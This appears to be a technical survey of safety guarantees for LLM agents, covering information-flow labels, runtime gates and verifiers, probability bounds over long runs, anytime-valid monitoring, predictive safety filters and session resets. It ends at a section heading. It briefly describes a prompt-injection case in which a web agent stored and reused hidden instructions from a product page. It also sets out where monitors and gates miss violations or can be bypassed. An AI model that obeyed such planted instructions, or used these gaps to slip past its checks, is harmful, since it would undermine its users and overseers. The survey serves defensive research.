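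*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. When the system combines several pieces of data, the result gets the most restrictive labels among them. For example, a summary of a trusted public document and an untrusted secret email is both untrusted and secret. A rule can then forbid the agent from sending secret data to a public website, or from using an untrusted value as the recipient of a payment.

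The rule for combining labels ensures that anything computed from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. This invariant holds after any number of steps, so a value that came from an email at step 1 is still labelled untrusted at step 5,000. If the agent saves the value in a long-term store, the store has to save the label too, or the guarantee ends with the session.

Labels can also make a gate stricter as a run gets longer. If an agent reads one untrusted email, its whole transcript becomes untrusted, and so does everything it writes afterwards. Eventually the gate might block almost every important action. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the language model that plans the agent's actions.

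*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL keeps the guarantee outside the agent. A privileged language model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts information, such as an email address, from untrusted text but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program and stores each result with labels for its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary Python checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

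*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents FIDES, gives a formal model of such planners and concludes that tracking labels during a run can enforce integrity and explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy covers secret data that the system copies or uses in a calculation, but not everything an observer might infer from the agent's behaviour. Schneider had already pointed out that a general ban on information leaks isn't a property of individual runs, because judging what an observer could learn means comparing a run with others that might have happened.

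Labels keep track of where data came from over any number of steps, but not of the order of actions or their total cost. CaMeL's policies therefore can't naturally express "an approval must come before each shutdown" or "the purchases must total at most 100". CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds rules about order and checks the plan against them before it runs. It turns the plan into a finite transition system and passes it to the model checker nuXmv. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model receives the counterexample and revises the plan.

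Because the whole plan exists before the first tool call, CaMeLoT can also check liveness rules. In one example, an agent that handles security alerts must eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven plans for this agent, each breaking a different rule. Two were liveness rules, four concerned the order of actions, and one concerned untrusted data. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one involving untrusted data. This difference was expected, because Nikolaou and colleagues had designed most of the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

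Label tracking can prevent useful work even when there is no attack. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no prompt injections. CaMeL blocked 26 of the plans, and another 22 didn't accomplish the task. FIDES's developers report only a modest loss of usefulness on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, compared with agents without such protection.

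### When blocking leaves the task undone

A gate can keep its guarantee by refusing every action, so evaluators also need to measure how it affects task completion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a result from one study, which it calls the verifier tax. A verifier blocked 94% of the forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a rule.

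The figures come from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Some agents acted directly. Others had to submit each action to a verifier, which either used general checks or also received the company's rules. A separate audit then looked for violations in every run, such as changing an order before confirming the customer's identity. The table compares the direct agents with those whose verifier had the rules:

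| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion was already between 0 and 2.6% without the verifier, so the verifier didn't cause the low rate. Adding it raised that rate slightly in three of the four settings and made little difference to overall completion. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

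The verifier was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, not a gate in the sense of a small program with a proof. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier, so it had little effect on the results, but a system with this rule can't guarantee that it blocks anything.

The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. In the same setting, at least 97% of the successfully completed tasks contained a violation. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the verifier and the audit counted different things. Most of the violations the audit found involved identifiers the model had made up, which a program could detect by comparing each identifier with the earlier tool results.

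Allowing more turns didn't solve the problem. In a separate experiment with GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased completion from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further improvement. But the same model had completed about 21% of the retail tasks in the main experiment with a 15-turn limit. This large discrepancy makes the exact percentages unreliable, and according to the survey, the finding rests on a single study that nobody has independently replicated.

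Later results with deterministic gates are more encouraging. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used a newer version of the airline benchmark and an older small model, GPT-4o-mini. They wrote four gates as short programs that read the airline's database directly, so the gates didn't depend on what the agent remembered or what the customer claimed. One gate also used the session's history to check that the agent had read a record before changing it.

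The gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with new random seeds produced almost the same improvement. Blocking helped because the airline's tools would carry out forbidden changes without an error message. Refusing a wrongful cancellation, for example, keeps it from spoiling the final result and gives the agent a chance to do something else. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

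Nearly all the benefit came from the gate that checked whether a reservation could be cancelled. It fired 161 times, each time correctly. The gate for baggage rules fired correctly in only 2 of 42 cases, so it mostly blocked legitimate changes. Some agents also failed to recover from a correct refusal. In one task, the agent kept triggering the gate and failed all five attempts.

Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, so the improvement might be smaller on other tasks. On retail tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden changes, similar gates didn't help. The software also allowed an action if the gate's code crashed. This avoids unnecessary refusals, but a gate meant to provide a guarantee has to refuse when it can't complete its check.

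*Soteria* combines a gate with a plan for what to do after a refusal. Before each tool call, its monitor adds the proposed call to the full record of earlier calls and checks every rule against the extended record, so rules can refer to the whole history of the task. If the monitor refuses a call, the agent consults the plan for another way to continue.

Across 207 tasks and four language models, the agents never violated the formal rules. Claude Opus 4.6 safely completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 52.0% and 46.5% without protection. Adding the monitor to agents that already had checked plans didn't reduce overall completion on the airline tasks, which rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash.

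The absence of violations is weaker evidence than the improvement in task completion, because the audit used the same rules that the monitor enforced. The developers also corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The benchmarks, however, judged task completion separately from the rules. The improvement in completion was smaller on the third benchmark, which consists of long tasks involving files, documents and a computer terminal. The best model safely completed only 18.6% of those tasks, up from 11.6% without protection.

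## How probability bounds change with the length of a run

A gate can keep the purchasing agent within its budget, but it can't stop the agent from misreading a document or buying the wrong thing. A guarantee about failures like these can usually only bound their probability, and the bound nearly always depends on how long the agent runs.

### Small risks over many steps

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps. Its chance of completing T steps without a failure is 0.9999^T. Its chance of failing at least once is about 1% over 100 steps, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000.

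Memory makes an agent's steps depend on each other, so you can tell little about the risk for a whole run from the average failure rate per step. Suppose two agents both fail at an average of 1 in 10,000 steps, in runs of 10,000 steps. The first starts one run in 10,000 with a corrupted memory and fails at every step of that run, but never fails in any other, so its chance of failing in a given run is 0.01%. The second fails exactly once in every run, at a random step, so its chance is 100%. Adding up the failure chances for all the steps gives an upper limit on the risk for the run that holds for any kind of dependence, but for both agents that limit is 100%.

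An exact calculation needs the chance h_t of a first failure at step t, given that the agent hasn't failed before. The chance of a run of T steps without a failure is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T)

This product approaches 0 as the run gets longer if h_t never falls below some fixed positive number, but it levels off above 0 if h_t falls quickly enough. For example, if h_t starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every 1,000 steps, the total chance of failure never exceeds about 18%.

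Evidence from real agents shows that errors at successive steps are strongly dependent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the software tasks, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In the computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

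With the software figures, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong over a long enough run. If errors were independent, a run of 28 steps, the average for the software runs, would have a 25% chance of having no errors. Because errors cluster, the chance is about 43%. Clustering produces more runs without errors, but also more runs with many errors. Some of the clustering may arise because the data combine easy and hard tasks. A wrong step is more likely to come from a hard task, where the next step is also more likely to be wrong.

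Agents also recover from mistakes. In runs with at least one mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment, such as a failing test that exposes a bug. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

Recovery matters less for safety properties, because a run that has violated one can't become safe again. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that ended with the task solved. The agent has to correct its error before the error causes a violation. For example, the purchasing agent can lose track of its spending and still be safe if it recovers the correct total before it overspends.

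There may be plenty of time for such a correction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the original fault typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contained only failures, so the study doesn't measure how often agents recover. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that about 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resemble a pattern in which earlier mistakes lead the agent to make more.

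Researchers have also fitted failure rates to METR's data on tasks of different lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need fitted the data well. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted new evidence that the rate falls with task length. In the newer model, the chance of success on a task of length t is

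0.5^((t/H)^k)

where H is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1, but k was about 0.6 for most AI agents. On a task ten times as long as H, the predicted success rate is then about 6% instead of 0.1%. On a task a tenth as long as H, it is 84% instead of 93%.

The tasks in these data differ in difficulty, and t measures human working time rather than the agent's steps, so a falling failure rate doesn't show that an agent becomes safer as it runs. The model also predicts that the success rate approaches 0 for very long tasks, because the failure rate falls too slowly to prevent this. Estimates for high reliability are especially uncertain. Ord reports that another curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

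### What clean test runs can show

Testing whole runs requires no assumption about how the steps within a run depend on each other. Suppose a tester performs n independent runs and none fails. If the true failure rate per run is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%.

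The bound applies only to runs of the same length under the same conditions. For example, the purchasing agent forgets how much it has spent when it writes a summary at the end of step 50. It never overspends in 3,000 tests of 50 steps each, so the tester correctly concludes that its failure rate over 50 steps is at most 0.1%. But if the agent usually spends its whole budget in the first 50 steps and then tries to buy something else, it will overspend in almost every run of 100 steps.

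These runs can be counted as 150,000 clean steps only if every step carries the same independent risk of failure, and the summary at step 50 violates that assumption. If it held, the bound would be 1 failure in 50,000 steps, and the chance of failure over 10,000 steps would be at most 18%.

Testing whole runs also takes longer as the runs get longer. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs fail takes about 30,000 runs with no failures. If each run takes eight hours, that is about 27 years of running time, although a tester can run many copies at once. The copies need separate memories, because one corrupted record in a shared memory could affect them all.

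Ding and colleagues describe always-on agents, whose tasks all form one run. If that run is clean, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 95% at 95% confidence, which is almost useless. Testers can get more information by starting many copies from the agent's current memory, but the resulting bound applies only to runs no longer than those tests.

### A bound from one-step checks

Another method limits the risk over many steps by checking only what can happen in one step. It uses a function B that assigns a non-negative number to each state, including the agent's memory. B has to meet two conditions:

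- It is at least 1 in every bad state.
- From any other state, its expected value after one step is at most c higher than its current value.

The chance of reaching a bad state within T steps is then at most B(start) + cT.

To see why, suppose each run stops as soon as it reaches a bad state, so that B keeps its value from then on. The average value of B over all possible runs starts at B(start) and rises by at most c at each step, so after T steps it is at most B(start) + cT. If a fraction f of the runs have reached a bad state, those runs contribute at least f to the average, and the others can't reduce it because B is never negative. So f is at most B(start) + cT.

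The steps don't have to be independent, because the second condition must hold in every state, whatever the agent remembers. When c is 0, B is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. A function that proves a bound in this way is called a supermartingale certificate.

For example, suppose the purchasing agent starts with a false memory in 1% of runs, and at each step a correct memory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming false. Count every state with a false memory as bad, and let B be 0 when the memory is correct and 1 when it is false. B then averages 0.01 at the start, and c is 0.00001. This example is simple enough to calculate the true probability as well:

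| Steps | Upper bound | True probability of a false memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 10.4% |
| 99,000 | 100% | 63% |

At 99,000 steps, the bound no longer rules anything out, so the certificate is useful only for short runs.

If c is 0, the bound is B(start) for runs of any length. An inductive invariant is a special case in which B is 0 inside the set and 1 outside. No transition leaves the set, so the expected value of B never rises, and the chance of failure is 0.

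Persistent noise often makes such a bound impossible. Suppose that from every safe state, an agent has at least a 1% chance of failing within the next 1,000 steps. Its chance of surviving n such periods is at most 0.99^n, which approaches 0 as n grows. The agent will therefore eventually fail with probability 1, so no choice of B can prove a lower probability of failure. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a related 2023 correction by So, Clark and Fan, who showed that one class of barrier functions does not provide the almost certain safety under random disturbances that earlier work had claimed.

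A bound for all time is possible if the risk eventually ends. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of finishing its task and a 0.01% chance of failing. Let B be 0 after it finishes, 1 after it fails, and 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.0099, while it is still working. The expected value of B stays the same at every step, so c is 0. The agent has at most a 1% chance of ever failing, even though its running time has no fixed limit. An agent that starts another task whenever it finishes one does not have this guarantee.

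Even when c can't be 0, engineers can make it much smaller. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with three correct copies of its total and repairs them after each step, as in the earlier defence against attackers. If each copy independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming wrong during a step, the chance that at least two do so in the same step is about 3 in 10 billion. The bound then takes about 33 million steps to reach 1%, instead of 1,000. This calculation fails if one mistake can corrupt all the copies.

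### Certificates and interval models for neural policies

Finding B by hand is difficult for a neural policy, so researchers train a second neural network to represent it. As with neural invariants, a verifier then has to check the conditions for every state. For continuous states, it can check a grid of points and require a safety margin large enough to cover the gaps between them. With 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points. Adding a hidden memory of 32 numbers would multiply that by 10^64.

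Very low probability bounds are harder to check. To show the chance of failure is below one in a million, B has to rise from less than 0.000001 at the start to 1 in a bad state. A function this steep needs a larger margin or a finer grid. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites work by Badings, Koops and colleagues that addresses this with logarithmic certificates, which cover the same range with much smaller numbers.

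Newer work extends certificates to more kinds of claims and models. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) covers a class of specifications that includes both safety and liveness properties. The 2026 work on parametric Markov decision processes covers models whose transition probabilities contain unknown values. But all these methods still need a mathematical model of the environment.

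Interval models are another way to calculate probabilities for a neural policy. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities set by a neural network. They group nearby states and calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action within each group. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. From these ranges, a model checker calculates the highest possible probability of failure within k steps.

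The true chance can't exceed that result, but it may be much lower. Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units and obtained different bounds depending on how they grouped the states:

| Task | Steps | Lowest bound | Highest bound | Time for lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, from a large range of starting states | 20 | 0% | 63% | 33 minutes |
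| Keep a car behind the one ahead | 7 | 3.1% | 62% | 152 minutes |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 69 minutes |

For the car, the same seven steps gave a bound of 3.1% in one case and 62% in another, so most of the higher figure came from the approximation. These were typically the longest runs the program could check within three hours. The exact Markov chains of Gross and Spieker don't have this step limit, but they require a finite number of states and a policy without memory.

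### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

People who monitor a running agent usually check its results repeatedly, which can invalidate an ordinary statistical test. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the tester looks once, at a time chosen in advance. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied such a test after every new observation in evaluation data where nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

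An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often people check the results or when they stop. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's wealth doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20.

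This is the supermartingale bound with c = 0. Let B be the gambler's wealth divided by 20, and let a bad state be one in which the wealth has reached 20. B starts at 0.05 and is at least 1 in every bad state, so the chance of ever reaching a bad state is at most 5%. A tester who rejects the claim when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

This kind of bet can also justify the 3/n rule. The gambler bets everything on each run being clean, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were q. The gambler's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − q) after each clean run, reaches 20 after about 3/q clean runs, and drops to 0 after a failure. The tester can therefore stop at any time before the first failure and use the 3/n bound. The bound is invalid if the tester discards a failed batch and repeats the test until one is clean.

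*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a betting test to agents that rewrite their own instructions. Such an agent often tests each proposed change on a small set of questions and keeps it if the score rises. After hundreds of proposals, some useless changes will pass by luck.

PACE runs the old and new versions on the same questions and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. The wealth rises by half when only the new version is right and falls by half when only the old one is. The agent adopts the change if the wealth reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, but with one loss it needs ten wins.

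In one experiment, small language models received proposals that offered no large improvement. With the usual rule, they adopted an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these didn't help when tested separately. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. With PACE, the models adopted fewer than one change per run on average and kept roughly their original accuracy. In another experiment, which included one change known to help, PACE adopted only that change. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and each experiment used only three to five random seeds.

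The 5% guarantee applies to each proposed change separately. If an agent considers 200 useless changes, it could adopt up to 10 of them on average. A stricter rule could allow a false adoption chance of 0.05/(i(i + 1)) for proposal i, which would keep the total chance of any false adoption to at most 5%, however many proposals there are. But by the 200th proposal, the new version would need 34 wins in a row instead of 8, and the main experiments used only 40 test questions. ZayxShawn tried a different correction across proposals and found that it sometimes missed the one real improvement.

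The guarantee has another gap because the agent reuses the same questions throughout the run. Earlier results can influence later proposals, so a new version may be better on those questions without being better in general. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question. PACE also compares only the accuracy of the two versions, so it could approve a change that makes the agent more accurate but less safe.

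The same mathematics can be used to decide when to raise an alarm during a run. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes such an alarm for tool-using agents, with updates possible after each retrieval, tool call or batch of runs. As long as the agent's risk stays acceptable, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen value, such as 5%.

A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch a real problem. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out this weakness in sequential tests and shows how to limit missed detections instead, though this causes more false alarms. Monitors also take time to detect a real problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a monitor on a question-answering model that received increasingly difficult questions. The error risk passed the allowed level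 at time 280, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until about time 500.

That delay may be acceptable for frequent, minor errors, but it makes the method much less useful against a rare, irreversible failure, because the failure itself may be the first evidence of a problem.

### Predicting a violation during a run

A monitor can also try to predict a violation early enough to prevent it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this by learning a Markov chain from an agent's earlier runs. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each moment by whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. It then counts how often the agent moves from each combination to each of the others. In 31 of the 184 cases where the agent was in the kitchen with the stove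 off, it went on to turn the stove on, which gives that transition a probability of about 17%.

During a new run, ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If the chance falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or warns it and asks it to reconsider. The results for a household agent using GPT-4o-mini show how much the threshold matters:

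| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on a self-driving system in a simulator. With a threshold of 70%, it warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds before the violation, and the shortest would leave no time to react.

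These probabilities have no formal guarantee. ProbGuard's developers calculate that estimating them to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 recorded runs for the driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household models. They used 30 for each. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* likewise concludes that runtime monitoring, the most mature way to enforce safety rules on these agents, provides guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

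More data wouldn't fix a chain that leaves out relevant memory, as the ProbGuard paper acknowledges. Suppose a monitor for the purchasing agent records only the true spend. It can't distinguish an agent that has spent 100 and remembers doing so from one that has spent 100 and forgotten. It therefore gives both the same chance of staying safe, although only the second is likely to overspend.

The calculation also depends on the run ending. In a finite Markov chain where every state has some path to a violation, an endless run from any state reaches a violation with probability 1, so the monitor would intervene at every step. For an agent that never finishes, the monitor has to calculate the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps instead, and repeat the calculation as the agent runs.

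## When a bounded check can be renewed

Repeating a short check throughout a run doesn't by itself guarantee anything beyond the steps each check covers. The checks can support a guarantee for runs of any length if each one also confirms that the agent can still reach a state where a proven fallback keeps it safe forever.

### A plan that ends somewhere safe

Suppose again that the purchasing agent can take out the subscription that is free at first and then charges 5 on each of the next three steps. A predictive safety filter looks ahead from the current state whenever the agent proposes an action, whereas a shield works out every safe state in advance.

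Suppose the filter looks three steps ahead and checks only that the total stays at or below 100. The agent has spent 90 and proposes the subscription. Over the three steps the total would be 90, 95 and 100, so the filter allows it. One step later, the next three totals are 95, 100 and 105. Refusing other purchases can't prevent the last charge, so the agent no longer has a way to stay within the limit.

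To prevent this, the filter also requires each plan to end in a terminal set, which contains only states from which a known fallback keeps the system safe forever. Here the fallback is to refuse everything, and the terminal set contains the states with no charges remaining and a total of at most 100. The filter now checks four steps, the subscription followed by three steps of refusals. From a total of 90, the plan ends at 105, so the filter refuses the subscription. From 85, it ends at 100 with no charges remaining, so the filter allows it.

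With the same terminal set and only three steps, every plan would end with one charge outstanding, and the filter would refuse the subscription even if the agent had spent nothing. So a short horizon makes this filter stricter, but not less safe. Conversely, the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that the terminal set can be small and simple, because planning ahead enlarges the region from which the filter can certify safety.

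### Why the guarantee has no step limit

The filter always stores the rest of the last plan that passed, and it needs one such plan before the run starts. At each step it does the following:

1. It searches for a plan of N steps that begins with the agent's proposed action, stays safe throughout and ends in the terminal set.
2. If it finds one, it carries out the first action and stores the rest.
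3. If it doesn't, it rejects the proposal and carries out the next action of the stored plan.
4. If the stored plan has run out, the system is already in the terminal set, and the fallback takes over.

The proof is by induction on the claim "from the current state, the stored plan followed by the fallback is safe forever". The claim holds at the start. When a new plan passes, the check covers its N steps and the terminal set covers everything after. When no new plan passes, the filter uses one action of the old plan, and the remaining plan is shorter but still ends in the terminal set. The claim therefore holds after every step, so it is an inductive invariant of the state and the stored plan together.

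*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) applies this argument to learned controllers. Its filter first searches for the safe action closest to the controller's proposed action. Only if that search fails does it follow the rest of an old plan, which gets shorter with each step. If the fallback also keeps the system inside the terminal set, a full-length plan always exists, because the filter can add one step of the fallback to the end of the old plan. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, meaning that once the planning problem has a solution, it has one at every later step.

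The unbounded part of the guarantee comes entirely from the terminal set. Someone has to prove in advance that the fallback works from every state in that set, and checks during the run cannot replace this proof. With that proof, the guarantee still holds if the solver runs out of time, because the filter uses the stored plan. In the earlier methods, a timeout left the property undecided.

The old plan must also work in the real system, where the model's predictions are slightly wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this error by tightening the limits at each successive step of a plan. With the values they chose for a simulated pendulum, a 20-step plan can use only about 62% of the permitted range at its last step. The same formula would leave no range by step 58, so a longer horizon eventually stops helping.

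The guarantee also becomes probabilistic. It holds only if, with a chosen probability, the model's error stays within its bound at every step of an endless run. Persistent noise that occasionally exceeds any fixed bound would break this condition, and renewing the check wouldn't restore it.

### A car that cannot leave the track

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested such a filter on a real 1:28-scale remote-controlled car, on a track 80 centimetres wide, in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*. The filter planned 60 steps ahead, 80 times a second, so each plan covered only 0.75 seconds. Its terminal set consisted of states near the centre line from which a simple steering rule would keep the car on the track.

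In one test, a person steered the car with a joystick and deliberately missed corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter left safe commands almost unchanged and overrode the others, and the car stayed on the track. In another, a neural network learned to race by imitating an expert controller. The filter intervened often in the first round of training but hardly at all in a later one.

The proof doesn't fully cover this experiment. The terminal set is invariant only while the track's curvature stays constant, but the real track's curvature changed between segments. The software also treated the track limits and the terminal set as soft constraints, so the solver could violate them, with a penalty, when it found no better plan. To check the terminal set, Tearle and colleagues searched for violations from 1,000 random starting points and found none, which is good evidence but not a proof.

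*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) tests a newer filter, formulated without a terminal set, in 100 simulated parking scenarios of up to 50 seconds each. The filter caused no collisions, and the car reached a parking space in 98 scenarios when the filter planned one second ahead and in 99 when it planned two. These tests do not guarantee the same results in longer runs.

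The missing terminal set also matters less in the simulation than it would on a road. The obstacles don't move, and the simulated car reaches any commanded speed, including zero, at the next step, so it can stop almost at once and stay safe. A car that needs distance to brake could pass a one-second check and still be unable to stop in time.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture applies the same idea by switching between two controllers. An unverified advanced controller normally controls the system. A decision module monitors the system and switches to a simpler, verified baseline controller while recovery is still possible. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the baseline controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

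Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural controller and retrain it after it proposes an unsafe action.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes the need to verify the baseline controller in advance, which can be difficult. The baseline controller only suggests backup plans. The decision module simulates each plan and accepts it only if it is "permanently safe", meaning the system stays safe if it follows the plan and then repeats the last command forever. The safety proof uses the same induction as before.

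Mehmood and colleagues tested the decision module on 15 simulated F-16 aircraft, evenly spaced around a circle 90,000 feet across and all heading for the opposite side. The backup plans came from neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system, which the team had extended from pairs of aircraft to larger groups. When those networks controlled the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. With the decision module, no two aircraft came closer than 1,500.5 feet, just above the required 1,500.

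Each accepted plan had to end with every aircraft nearly level and every pair moving apart. If two aircraft are moving apart and fly straight at constant speed, they will keep moving apart, so a check of finite length also covers the rest of the flight.

The paper's condition for a group of robots can accept a plan that leads to a collision. A plan passes if, at its end, no two robots are heading along lines that cross. But the paper counts robots as colliding if they come within 1.7 units of each other, so two robots approaching head-on along parallel lines 1 unit apart would pass the test and then collide. No robots collided in the reported simulation of 12, where the closest pair stayed 1.724 units apart. Requiring every pair to be moving apart, as for the aircraft, would fix the condition.

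Whether the guarantee lasts forever also depends on the model. The aircraft start with a backup plan of circling indefinitely, which the simulation allows because it doesn't track fuel.

### Starting each session afresh

A simpler way to renew a bounded proof is to end the run and start a new one. The proof covers any number of sessions if each one starts in a state the proof allows and ends within the proof's step limit.

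For example, the purchasing agent whose summary at the end of step 50 omits its spending is safe for its first 50 steps. If a program ends every session by the end of step 50 and starts the next one with a new budget of 100 and an empty memory, a 50-step check is enough for all sessions.

The reset has to cover the environment as well as the agent. Suppose the budget of 100 is for all sessions together, but the program clears only the agent's memory. If the agent spends 100 in the first session, it starts the second at (100, 0) and can overspend immediately. Without any reset, the original agent would have kept its running total and never overspent, so clearing only part of the state made it unsafe.

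Some information can carry over between sessions if the proof allows for it. For example, a proof might show that every session that starts with s = m and a total of at most 100 also ends that way. The next session can then keep both numbers. The allowed starting states serve the same purpose as a terminal set, because each session ends in a state where the bounded proof applies again.

A guarantee that covers each session separately is still weaker than one that covers their combined effect. If each session has its own budget of 100, a thousand sessions can spend 100,000 in total without any of them exceeding its budget. Enforcing a limit on the total requires a ledger that persists across resets.

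### What a reset leaves behind

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a deployed agent's state among the working context, the session history, persistent memory and the environment. In one case it cites, a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden there, and later recalled them on other websites. Clearing the conversation between those visits wouldn't have removed the instructions.

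Files, messages and permissions cause different problems for a proof. A file changes the state in which the next session starts. A message to another agent can bring a later reply that the proof didn't cover. If the agent gained write access to a database in one session and keeps it in the next, it can take actions that the verified transition rule doesn't include. Resetting one agent doesn't clear the posts on a message board that several agents can write to.

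Even the server that runs the model can carry something over, because it caches intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the server kept cache entries from an abandoned attempt. In 25 of 63 audited cases, these entries changed a protected decision, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in services that keep a session open across the interruption.

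A program can check much of this without a language model, by comparing identifiers for the files, transcript, memory and cache with those of the verified starting state. That check detects differences only in what was recorded. Shah and Kathrotia name unlogged side channels as an open problem in their own design.

### What a software agent can fall back on

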